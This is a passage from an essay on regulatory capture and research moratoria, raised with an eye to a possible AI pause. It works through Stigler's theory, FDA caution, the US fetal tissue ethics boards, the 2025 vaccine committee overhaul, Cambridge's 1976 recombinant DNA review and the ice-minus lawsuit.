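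The conditions for ending these pauses were a meeting, a policy or a set of rules, all of which people can complete. None required proof that the technology was safe. The calls to pause work on heritable editing and mirror life depend more on evidence or agreement about the activity itself, and neither has an end in sight. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is similar, since it demands scientific consensus and public support.

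A fixed date may work better than either kind of condition. Australia's five-year halt on xenotransplantation trials ended roughly on schedule in December 2009, when the country's health research council decided that trials could go ahead under regulation. The council could have extended the halt, but the fixed date meant that it had to make a decision.

These comparisons rest on very few cases. The recombinant DNA pause was short, voluntary and narrow, and the people running it wanted it to end, so any of these features could explain why it finished on time. The cases are also not a random sample, because historians remember Asilomar for being unusual, while appeals for restraint that everyone ignored have left little trace. The record would look worse if it included Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium, which turned into a permanent closure.

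The ending of all three completed pauses is weak evidence about whether a pause in AI would become permanent. If each had had a 50% chance of never ending, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that all three ended. Nobody can be sure what the pauses prevented either, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. For example, we can't tell whether the funding halt prevented a laboratory accident in 2015.

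## Why might a regulator come to serve a technology's opponents?

The officials who were late with the gain-of-function rules and the ministers who blocked modified crops had ordinary political reasons not to hurry, so capture is not needed to explain what they did. Theories of regulation address a more lasting problem, which is why a regulator would keep favouring one group at the public's expense. Most of them predict that the regulator will favour the industry, but the same reasoning sometimes predicts that it will favour the industry's opponents.

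### Why organised groups win

The classic explanation comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Unlike firms, governments can force people to pay for something or stop doing something. An industry can therefore gain a great deal from government through subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or price controls.

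One of Stigler's examples is the American quota on imported oil, which he thought cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American. Hardly anyone would study oil policy, let alone change their vote, to save $25. But the quota was worth billions to the oil refiners, so they had good reason to lobby and contribute to campaigns. A politician who opposed it would have earned little gratitude from voters and might have faced a well-funded challenger at the next election.

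Stigler also studied American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He found that limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and the average rail journey was longer, which made trucks less of a threat. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail journey. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

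The comparison between states is weaker evidence than it looks. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese repeat Daniel Carpenter's objection that states with long rail journeys may have had fewer people. Heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there, so a regulator who cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

### When opponents have more at stake

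Like the railways in the truck example, dairy producers were an established industry that used regulation to hold back a new technology. Their target was margarine, a cheaper substitute for butter. By the mid-1880s, seven American states had banned its manufacture and sale, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged manufacturers $600 a year for a licence. The bill's sponsor, Senator Warner Miller of New York, said openly that he did not aim to raise much revenue.

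New industries are often poorly placed to resist their opponents. Stigler thought that politics effectively excluded the smallest industries unless they had some special advantage. The people who would benefit from a technology in the future are weaker still, because most of them don't know they will benefit. A patient who will need a new drug in 2040 cannot lobby for it today. But someone who would die in a laboratory accident in 2040 cannot lobby to prevent it either, so the theory does not automatically predict an advantage for opponents. The advantage depends on whether anyone is organised to speak for either group now.

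A technology's customers can protect it from opponents. Stigler found that states with many livestock farmers were slower to require licences for vets, probably because the farmers would have paid higher fees. Opponents should therefore find it easiest to obstruct a technology before many people depend on it.

Unlike a large company, campaigners depend on supporters who benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they contribute, so many of them will leave the work to others. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, notes that public interest groups have found ways around this, such as recruiting wealthy sponsors or offering benefits only to members. Strong moral conviction presumably helps too, since it may lead people to campaign even when they have nothing to gain.

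Later economists added such groups to the theory. According to Carrigan and Coglianese, Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory in 1976 so that regulators seek as much support as they can get from all the groups involved, and no single industry gets everything it wants. This version fits the history better than Stigler's "as a rule," which was too strong. In the 1970s Congress passed environmental and consumer laws that industry had opposed, and it soon began to remove rules that had protected airlines and trucking companies from competition. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits Stigler with opening up the political analysis of regulation, but not with settling how societies should regulate.

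### When the losing side helps design the regulator

Opponents can shape a regulator even if they fail to prevent a technology from being licensed. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes, summarises a 1989 chapter in which the political scientist Terry Moe explained how this happens. Passing a law usually requires compromise, so groups that did not want a new agency still influence its design. Moe concluded that such groups "are dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy". They ask for rights to present evidence, to appeal and to delay, and for formal assessments of each decision's effects.

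The winners can make matters worse by writing detailed mandates and rigid procedures to bind whoever runs the agency later, because they know their rivals may win the next election. They would not choose these rules if they cared only about making the agency effective. When the United States created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to regulate workplace safety, labour unions added clumsy devices to force it to act, and businesses obtained a fragmented structure that made action harder.

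Obstructive procedures help whichever side prefers what happens if the regulator does not decide. Businesses wanted a weak workplace regulator because it would leave them alone. Under a licensing system, a weak regulator holds up applicants, who cannot start without a permit. Suppose a legislature considers banning a type of experiment but decides to require a permit instead. Those who wanted the ban can then ask for a public hearing, an environmental assessment and a right of appeal for every application. Each request may be reasonable, but if there are five such steps and each takes six months, no experiment can start for two and a half years.

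Procedures can be expensive even when nobody is trying to obstruct anything. Stigler cites an estimate that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of the delays and other costs of federal reviews. According to the Niskanen Center, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which set some of the basic rules for American agencies, was an attempt to reassure lawyers and businesses alarmed by the New Deal and the government's wartime powers.

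Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed a related theory in a 1987 article, which is summarized in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. Legislators cannot supervise every decision an agency makes, but they can choose whom it must consult, what evidence it must consider and who has the burden of proof. These choices can "stack the deck" for the groups the legislators want to help, even if the agency's staff follow every rule honestly.

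Who bears the burden of proof may matter most. American drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Under a 1976 law on industrial chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. When the evidence is uncertain, the drug rule keeps a product off the market, while the chemicals rule keeps it on. Neither result is capture if the legislature openly chose the rule.

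Evidence for the deck-stacking theory is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, paid doctors. During public consultation, the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to help. The theory predicts the opposite. The result fits Stigler's reasoning better, because people who expect to lose income have a strong reason to object.

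### Why officials may prefer to refuse

A regulator can become too cautious even if no opponents organise, because the public usually notices when it approves something harmful but not when it refuses something beneficial. If an approved drug proves dangerous, the victims' relatives can name the official who approved it, but nobody can tell which patients a good drug would have saved if the regulator hadn't rejected it.

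Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of killing 100 people and a 90% chance of saving 50. On average, approval would cause 10 deaths and prevent 45. An official who counted all deaths equally would approve it. But if she expected five times as much blame for a death the drug caused as for one it could have prevented, the 10 deaths would count as 50 against the 45 prevented, and she would refuse.

Drug approval in the United States has given officials some reason to think this way. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up the sedative thalidomide because she was not satisfied with the evidence on its safety. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award, which officials who approve a good drug quickly seldom get. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then the head of the FDA,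 complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. He had an interest in defending his agency, but members of Congress do have more to gain from investigating a scandal with visible victims.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to work out how strict the FDA should be. By convention, a drug that does not work should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. A stricter limit would keep out more useless drugs, but would also fail more drugs that work. Isakov and his colleagues used data on the death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm from both kinds of mistake, and calculated the limit that would do the least harm overall.

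For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit was about 24 to 28%. For prostate cancer, it was about 1.2 to 1.5%, which is stricter than the conventional 2.5%. The study therefore suggests that a single standard is much too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, not that the FDA is too cautious in general. Fear of blame alone would instead make the agency too strict everywhere. The FDA also has faster procedures for serious diseases, so its decisions vary more than the convention suggests.

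Regulators are blamed more evenly for delays and for harmful approvals when the people waiting for a technology can organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental drugs, and the agency made access easier over the next few years. Unlike most people who would benefit from a delayed technology, the activists knew they stood to benefit and that they were running out of time.

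Other pressures can also outweigh the fear of an accident. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, was responsible for both the safety and the economic success of drilling. Shapiro argues that this conflict deterred it from regulating strictly, because strict rules would have slowed production. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. How strongly asymmetric blame influences officials therefore depends on what else they will have to answer for.

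### Bootleggers and Baptists

Moral opponents of an activity sometimes have commercial allies. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", a reference to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, which gave politicians a respectable reason to support them too. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups did not need to cooperate.

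The campaign against margarine was similar in some ways. Dairy producers wanted less competition, but some traders were selling margarine as butter, and honest labelling was a reasonable demand. A group founded in 1882 called itself the National Association for the Prevention of Adulteration of Butter. Fraud could justify a labelling law, but it was a poor reason to ban correctly labelled margarine.

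The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to government regulation, thinks AI safety could produce a similar alliance. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but worries that large AI companies will support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and will use the advocates' arguments to justify them. Officials who know little about a new technology may also come to see mainly its risks if they hear mostly from safety advocates. This is an argument about incentives, however, and R Street does not identify an AI rule that an established company obtained this way.

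The alliance between companies and the technology's opponents would also be less stable for a moratorium than for costly regulation. A company can profit from rules that it can meet and its rivals cannot, but a halt on all frontier training would stop its own next model too. It might still gain if its current model was the best on the market and the halt kept rivals from catching up. Decisions on which the two partners disagree, such as whether to exempt existing products, could show which one a regulator is serving. A regulator that grants the exemption is probably more useful to the companies.

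### Does waiting strengthen the industry?

If young industries are politically weak, they may not stay weak. In *Regulating AI*, Stanford political economist Callander (2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn how to regulate a technology, and an industry that gains power as it grows. Callander assumes that people discover most of a technology's effects on society only by using it, so policymakers learn faster when the industry grows faster. But by the time they know which rules they want, the industry may be able to block those rules.

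An industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, where those votes are, and how much public sympathy and money it has. Money can arrive quickly. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. The first successful companies can also lobby for technical standards that suit their products, which gives later companies a reason to copy their approach even if another would have been better or safer.

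A moratorium would stop the industry from growing, but on Callander's assumptions it would also stop most of the learning. It would help policymakers only if researchers could study the dangers without wider use of the technology. Amodei's claim that researchers can still learn a great deal about alignment from existing models suggests that this is at least partly possible for AI.

Callander would rather let the industry grow while limiting its influence. A legislature could give an independent agency clear authority over AI early on, before companies and activists can seek out the existing agency that suits them best. Governments could also try to keep the richest firms from also having the most workers and the most popular products. Callander accepts that the industry might capture an independent agency.

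Regulating early may make capture by opponents more likely, a danger that Callander does not discuss. Moe thought that the choices made when an agency is founded usually matter more than later ones. If a legislature creates an agency while an industry is young, established competitors and committed opponents may have the most influence over its design. Waiting makes capture by industry more likely, but Callander's argument has no equations or data, so it cannot show when one danger becomes greater than the other. He also considers only how the industry's power changes over time, although opponents may gain support as well, particularly after an accident.

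### Captured or merely cautious?

These theories explain why capture might happen, but they don't show that it has happened to any particular regulator. Carpenter and Moss think capture is a real threat, but Tai notes in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that they found "a lack of solid or thorough evidence" behind many accusations. Carpenter has also observed that writers often blame capture for any regulation they disagree with. He and Moss require proof of intent and action, which Stigler's comparison of truck limits could not provide.

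Shapiro would presume that an agency is captured if it consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms want, and would let the agency or the firms prove otherwise. He reasons that most regulatory laws aim to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while firms usually want as little regulation as possible. Applying the same presumption to opponents would be unfair, because a safety regulator that is doing its job will often refuse dangerous projects, and each refusal will please opponents. The presumption would make more sense if the law also required the regulator to promote research and the regulator still refused every project.

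Which applications a body refuses is better evidence of capture than how many it refuses. Suppose that one review board in ten is captured and refuses 95% of all applications, while the other nine are cautious and refuse 80% of risky applications but only 10% of safe ones. If a board refuses ten risky applications in a row, the chance that it is captured rises from 10% to 38%. If it instead refuses one safe application, the chance rises to 51%, and after two it is 91%. The numbers are invented and the calculation treats each decision as independent, but it shows why a long list of refusals can be weak evidence. To apply this test, someone other than the board's critics must judge which applications were safe. Decisions by similar boards in other countries could help.

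Officials who refuse even safe projects might fear blame rather than oppose the technology. When they can share responsibility, for example because a respected foreign regulator has already approved the same project, frightened officials should become more willing to approve it, but committed opponents should not. If a board's refusals fall sharply after a few members leave, although the law, the evidence and the applications have not changed, those members' views probably mattered more than the board's mandate.

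The appointment of officials hostile to an industry doesn't by itself show that opponents have captured the regulator. Tai argues that governments should sometimes appoint such officials because the industry's pushback may offset their bias. Companies would also have to produce more information to win them over. This could work for an industry with money and lawyers, but a few university laboratories might not be able to push back hard enough.

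The most convincing evidence of capture would be officials helping one side in ways their job forbids. Reiss describes American aviation officials who let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft that violated a safety directive and warned it about upcoming inspections. The equivalent for opponents would be a committee member who secretly passed a confidential application to campaigners, or helped them write the objections that the committee later used to reject it.

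## Have opponents taken control of oversight bodies to stop research?

People opposed to a technology have gained control of American oversight bodies at least twice in recent years. In 2020 most members of a federal ethics board on fetal tissue had reportedly spoken against abortion or fetal tissue research before joining, and the board advised against funding 13 of the 14 projects it considered. In 2025 a health secretary who had campaigned against vaccines replaced every member of the government's vaccine committee. Elected governments made the appointments in both cases, so it is hard to distinguish capture from ordinary politics. Only the vaccine committee comes close to meeting all three parts of the test for capture, and it does not oversee research.

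In two older disputes, over in vitro fertilisation and fetal tissue transplants, scientists went without federal money for years even though the government's expert advisers had approved of their research.

### An ethics board with no members

From 1975, an Ethics Advisory Board had to review any study of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory, before the American government could fund it. The board first met in 1978. A year later it concluded that research on embryos up to 14 days old was acceptable if it aimed to make IVF safer or more effective and if scientists could not get the information any other way. According to the National Academies, the health secretary let the board's charter expire in 1980 without explanation. Boonstra notes in *Human Embryo and Fetal Research* that the board had not approved any applications for IVF research by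 then.

The rule requiring the board's approval stayed in force even though there was no working board, so no applicant could satisfy it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that a working board would receive more than 100 applications. Research on IVF continued with private money from patients, drug companies and universities, but the government had little influence over how clinics did it.

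Attempts to fill the gap failed. The health department published a draft charter for a new board in 1988 but did not appoint one. Congress had created its own Biomedical Ethics Board of 12 senators and representatives in 1985, but the board's expert advisers did not meet until 1988, when a report on fetal research was already overdue.

This was a de facto moratorium, but there is little evidence of capture. The board's one general ruling on IVF favoured the research, and an empty board makes no decisions to compare with its legal purpose. There is also no evidence that opponents of embryo research persuaded the department to let the charter lapse, which happened while Jimmy Carter was president. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, who left the board empty for the next 12 years, both opposed abortion and so had a motive, but a motive alone does not meet the test. An empty board may be more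 useful to opponents than a captured one, because nobody has to vote against a project or give reasons for refusing it.

Congress removed the requirement in June 1993, but federal money for embryo research did not follow. In 1994 a 19-member panel recommended that NIH fund some of this work, according to *Human Embryo Research* (Stith-Coleman, 1998). President Clinton then told NIH not to pay for creating embryos for research. In January 1996 Congress barred NIH from spending that year's budget on any human embryo research, and it passed similar bans for the next two years. The result for IVF researchers was much the same as before, but the restriction now came from a vote in Congress and had to be renewed each year.

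### Transplants of fetal tissue

The lack of an Ethics Advisory Board also affected research on fetal tissue transplants. In 1987 a review panel at NIH approved an experiment to transplant fetal nerve cells into a patient with Parkinson's disease. The director of NIH expected controversy and asked the health department for its view. In March 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, withheld approval from that experiment and all future transplants of tissue from induced abortions. *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics* (Fletcher, 1992) explains that federal rules called for the Ethics Advisory Board to consider such a proposal. There was no such board, so Windom asked NIH to convene a special panel.

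The panel voted 18 to 3 in December 1988 that federal funding was acceptable, provided that researchers followed 12 guidelines. For example, doctors should ask a woman to donate tissue only after she had decided to have an abortion, and she should not be able to choose who received it. The NIH director's advisory committee endorsed the panel's report unanimously. Windom left office that month without acting on it. In November 1989 Louis Sullivan, the new health secretary, extended the moratorium "indefinitely".

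Sullivan and his officials argued that successful transplants would encourage abortion, because a woman who was unsure might decide to have one if she thought it would help a sick person. At a congressional hearing in 1990, James Mason, Windom's successor, conceded that he had no evidence of such an effect from 30 years of other research with fetal tissue, but said transplants would be a much more powerful inducement than laboratory research. Fletcher, who had run the bioethics programme at NIH's hospital, objected that the government was prolonging a moratorium because of an untested guess. He also found it inconsistent to condemn the transplants while still funding other research that used tissue from abortions. But the panel had no direct evidence either, since nobody had studied how the prospect of donating tissue affected women's decisions.

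The government chose the word "indefinitely" for legal reasons. Mason testified that an indefinite moratorium differed little from a permanent one but was less likely to face a successful challenge in court. An unnamed official told *The New York Times* that a permanent prohibition would have required formal rule-making and public comment. The government therefore called its policy a moratorium partly to avoid the procedures for a ban.

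That was evasive, but it was not capture, because the panel gave its honest advice and the government publicly stated its reasons for rejecting it. Voters and legislators could respond, and they did. In July 1991 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end the moratorium, though with 16 votes fewer than it needed to override a veto. Clinton won the next presidential election and lifted the moratorium shortly after he took office in January 1993.

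### How a law against ethical vetoes made one easier

Congress then tried to stop future health secretaries from repeating what Sullivan had done. In the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993, it barred officials from adopting any policy against funding research on therapeutic transplants of fetal tissue. It also treated the 1988 panel's report as a standing finding that such research was ethical.

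For other research, the act limited the secretary's power to refuse money on ethical grounds. The secretary must first convene an ethics board, and may withhold the money if a majority of the board recommends it. If a majority recommends against it, the secretary can withhold the money only after finding the board's advice "arbitrary and capricious".

These rules would have made Sullivan's decision much harder, because his advisers disagreed with him. But the secretary appoints every member of the board. The act requires 14 to 20 members, including at least one lawyer, one ethicist, one practising physician and one theologian, and between a third and half must be accomplished scientists. It sets no requirements for members' opinions, so on a board of 15, a secretary who wants to refuse a project needs to find only eight people who agree.

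The act thus protected researchers from a secretary who acted alone, but not from one who chose the board carefully. It also gave such a secretary a recommendation from outside experts to support the refusal, which Sullivan had lacked. Each board dissolves 30 days after it submits its report, so an earlier administration's appointees cannot stay on to restrain a new administration.

### The fetal tissue board of 2020

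In June 2019 the first Trump administration ended research with fetal tissue from abortions in the government's own laboratories. For scientists elsewhere, it used the procedure in the 1993 act, as Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) recounts. The health secretary, Alex Azar, appointed a 15-member ethics board, which met once, on 31 July 2020, and voted on 14 proposals. The board had no authority over transplants for treatment because Congress had protected them in 1993.

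The votes appear in NIH's *Report of the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board* (2020), though without the names of those who cast them:

| Votes to withhold funds – not to withhold | Number of proposals | Examples of members' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 15–0 | 2 | Missing consent documents; no sign of a literature search |
| 14–1 | 3 | Alternatives to fetal tissue not properly considered; consent forms in foreign languages without translations |
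| 13–2, 12–3 or 11–3 | 4 | Number of specimens not stated; contradictory or incomplete consent forms |
| 10–5 | 3 | Disagreement over whether any alternative would work |
| 8–7 | 1 | Tissue needed only for a comparison |
| 6–9 | 1 | Stored tissue only; success could remove the need for more |

Critics said that at least 10 of the board's 15 members had some record of opposing abortion or fetal tissue research, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pro-Lifers Hail HHS Ethics Board's Findings Against Fetal Tissue Research*. These members included David Prentice, research director of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, and Tadeusz Pacholczyk, a priest who directed education at the National Catholic Bioethics Center. The critics' count combines two views, since a person can oppose abortion and still accept research on the tissue, just as surgeons use organs from murder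 victims without approving of murder. But two board members wrote in a dissent attached to the report that a large majority of the board had publicly opposed every kind of research with human fetal tissue.

ISSCR, the international society of stem cell researchers, said that the administration had perverted an ethics review to achieve "a near ban".

#### What the votes suggest

Capture is a plausible explanation for at most eight of the 13 rejections, because the other five applications probably had real faults. Both dissenters must have voted against the two that lost 15–0, and at least one of them must have voted against each of the three that lost 14–1.

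If ten members were opponents, at least four of them must have voted for the one project that succeeded. This suggests that not all of them opposed every project automatically. However, this project was unusually easy for an opponent to support, because it needed no new tissue and could have ended the demand for fetal tissue in that kind of research.

The 8–7 rejection is more troubling. Some members objected that the scientists wanted fetal tissue only to compare it with an alternative. But NIH had invited proposals for alternatives to mice with immune systems grown from fetal tissue, and had required applicants to compare their alternatives with those mice. The board acknowledged that this requirement constrained some of the proposals. If the rejected proposal was one of them, it was rejected partly because the scientists had followed the government's instructions.

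A few comments also suggest that no application would have satisfied the members who made them. One member called a study "too interwoven with the practice of abortion". Another asked whether a woman's consent to donate tissue could ever be valid in such circumstances. But the report does not show how many members agreed with these remarks.

#### The board's defenders

Supporters of the board thought it had corrected an existing bias. Mallory Quigley of the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, said earlier panels had leaned heavily towards people who favoured abortion and embryo research, and that this one was "more properly balanced". Kevin Donovan, a Georgetown University bioethicist who served on the board, hoped its decisions would encourage scientists to use methods that did not need fetal tissue.

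Pacholczyk said some scientists would like to fill ethics boards with like-minded researchers and exclude anyone who thought some research was always wrong, which he compared to letting foxes run the henhouse. He had a point. Lawrence Goldstein, a neuroscientist on the board and its most outspoken critic, had used fetal tissue in his own research. Goldstein thought NIH staff and scientific reviewers could do the job without an ethics board. That would leave many decisions to people in the same line of work as the researchers under review, which was also the complaint about Asilomar.

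#### Was it capture?

There is strong evidence that many members had made up their minds in advance, and some evidence that this affected the closer votes. The first part of the test is difficult to apply because, under the 1993 act, members consider whether "the nature of the research" makes it unethical to conduct or support. Someone who believes that all research with aborted tissue is wrong can honestly reject every project on that basis. A safety board that did the same would be ignoring its mandate, but an ethics board might not be.

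The Trump administration had also openly opposed this research, so the episode looks more like an elected government carrying out its policy through a board chosen to agree with it than like capture by outsiders. It was still a poor way to make the decision. An open ban would at least have spared applicants the work of justifying their sample sizes and consent forms in detail to a board whose majority may never have been open to persuasion.

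### Federal funding for fetal tissue research in 2026

The Biden administration reversed the restrictions in April 2021 and said it would not convene another ethics board. The second Trump administration then imposed a ban without convening one. On 22 January 2026, NIH (2026) announced that it would no longer fund research with fetal tissue from elective abortions, in its own laboratories or elsewhere. A day later, the health department told its other agencies to align their practices with the new policy, according to HHS's *Statement Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026).

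Scientists may still use federal money to study tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, but many say this tissue is often unsuitable. Researchers with existing grants can move the money to permitted work within the same project. NIH has also paused new submissions to its registry of embryonic stem cell lines, which could eventually affect many more scientists. In October the defence department adopted a similar ban on fetal tissue from elective abortions, as Ertelt (2026) reported on an anti-abortion news site in *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research*.

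NIH funding for research using human fetal tissue was already falling, from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million for 77 projects in the 2024 fiscal year, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue*. The earlier restrictions may have contributed, since a scientist planning five years of work has reason to avoid a method that any new president might ban. NIH attributes the decline to better alternatives, such as miniature organs grown from stem cells.

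NIH defended the 2026 ban mainly as a way to modernise science. The health department also gave an ethical reason, "the dignity of human life". That difference could matter in court, because the 1993 act restricts refusals on ethical grounds but does not stop NIH from preferring one scientific method to another. The government announced the ban openly as its own policy. Prentice, the former board member, called it a win for human dignity and for science, according to The Washington Stand's *NIH Discontinues Fetal Tissue Research Funding* (2026). ISSCR said it would undermine the development of new treatments.

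### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends who in the United States should receive which vaccines. It does not license vaccines, which is the FDA's job, and it has no authority over research. Its advice still matters to manufacturers, because doctors follow it and it affects what insurers must cover.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine panel and appointed others. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) calls Kennedy an anti-vaccine activist, a label he has rejected. Kennedy presented the change as a way to end industry capture, saying that the dismissed members had conflicts of interest with vaccine makers.

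That September the new committee recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, according to *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change* (Lee, 2025). It later weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which the committee advises, cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children.

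The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the CDC's cuts to the childhood schedule. The government appealed only the order blocking the appointees.

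Appeals judges questioned that order at a hearing on 6 October. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained what gave the court authority to block the appointees or why doing so was justified. The government could therefore win the appeal even if Kennedy's choices were unlawful. The appeals court had not ruled when the hearing was reported. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 10 November 2026) still described the committee's position as unsettled.

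This case fits the test better than the fetal tissue board does. The committee has a fairly clear purpose, to give expert advice on using vaccines to prevent disease. The official who chose its members had campaigned against vaccines for years, and a court found that he had ignored the legal limits on his choice. The committee's main decisions all went in the same direction. It is uncertain how many members had decided in advance, and whether the evidence could have justified any of their votes. Murphy's finding that members were unqualified and the committee unbalanced does not settle either question.

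Kennedy's defenders can point out that his views were already public when President Trump chose him and the Senate confirmed him. An elected government may change vaccine policy. But Congress had required balanced committees so that officials could not present their own opinions as independent advice. This requirement distinguishes Kennedy's case from that of Secretary Sullivan, who overruled his experts in 1989 but did not replace them.

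The court's remedy has left the committee without the 13 appointees and therefore without the quorum it needs to make recommendations. The government says that a court might block any new members too. By early October the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026) describes the cancellations, and medical societies have tried to issue advice in the committee's place. According to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*, the medical groups that sued accuse the health department of stalling its own appeal for months.

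The delay has had little effect on older vaccines because the court restored the earlier recommendations, but new vaccines depend on a committee that is not meeting. For example, the FDA recently approved a flu vaccine that had performed well in older adults, but federal decisions on how to use vaccines had stopped (Stobbe 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*). A vacancy can thus hold back a new product whether opponents caused it or a court did while trying to stop them.

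### A hostile city that let the research continue

Public hostility to a technology does not always lead to a hostile oversight board. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderate-risk recombinant DNA experiments. Some of its own biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor and a long-standing critic of Harvard, warned that scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. That July, more than a year after scientists had ended their own moratorium, the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later extended it.

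The city manager appointed eight residents to a review board. They included a doctor, a nurse, an engineer and a nun who worked at a hospital, but nobody who did recombinant DNA research. The members spent about 100 hours on the subject and questioned scientists from both sides, once in a mock trial.

In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under somewhat stricter conditions than NIH required. Laboratories would have to train their staff, monitor workers' health and check that they were using the intended strains of bacteria. A city committee would oversee the work. The council turned the recommendations into law in February and prohibited only the most dangerous class of experiment. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

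The board could have become a tool of the mayor's campaign. It may have avoided this partly because the city manager, not the mayor, chose its members, and they had no known commitment to either side. The extra conditions they set are also some evidence that the universities had not simply won them over. It also helped that the council had to keep renewing the temporary halt while the board worked, and that a laboratory could meet each of the board's conditions with money and effort.

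The board also had an easier question to decide than the fetal tissue panels did: whether the experiments would endanger residents. A sceptical member could learn enough about bacteria and laboratory design to change her mind. People who reject fetal tissue research because they think abortion is wrong will not change their minds after 100 hours of testimony about cell cultures. Cambridge is therefore a better model for disputes about safety than for disputes about whether to pursue a technology at all, and campaigns against advanced AI involve both.

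## Can opponents block research without controlling the body?

Opponents of a technology can block research without holding seats on the body that oversees it. They can ask a court to set aside an approval, persuade legislators to cut off money for reviews, object until the researchers give up, or get a local government to withhold a building permit. The overseers may do their job properly throughout, so this is not capture, but it can stop an experiment just as effectively.

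### A lawsuit against the first field trial

Some common bacteria help ice form on leaves, which damages crops in a light frost. In September 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked NIH for permission to spray crops with bacteria they had altered so that they no longer helped ice form. They hoped these "ice-minus" bacteria would displace the natural ones. No NIH-approved outdoor release of genetically engineered organisms had yet taken place.

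NIH's committee on recombinant DNA at first voted for the experiment by only seven to five, with two abstentions, and the director postponed a decision. The scientists then cut the number of test sites from six to one. In April 1983 the committee backed the smaller version 19 to 0, and the director approved it in June. NIH had invited public comments on the original proposal but received none.

That September the activist Jeremy Rifkin, his Foundation on Economic Trends and several others sued, relying on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The act requires federal agencies to write a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency can first write a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether an action needs a full statement. NEPA does not forbid harmful projects, so plaintiffs who win usually get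 only a better document, but the project may have to wait for it. In May 1984, about a week before the spraying was due to start, a judge halted the experiment and barred NIH from approving similar ones.

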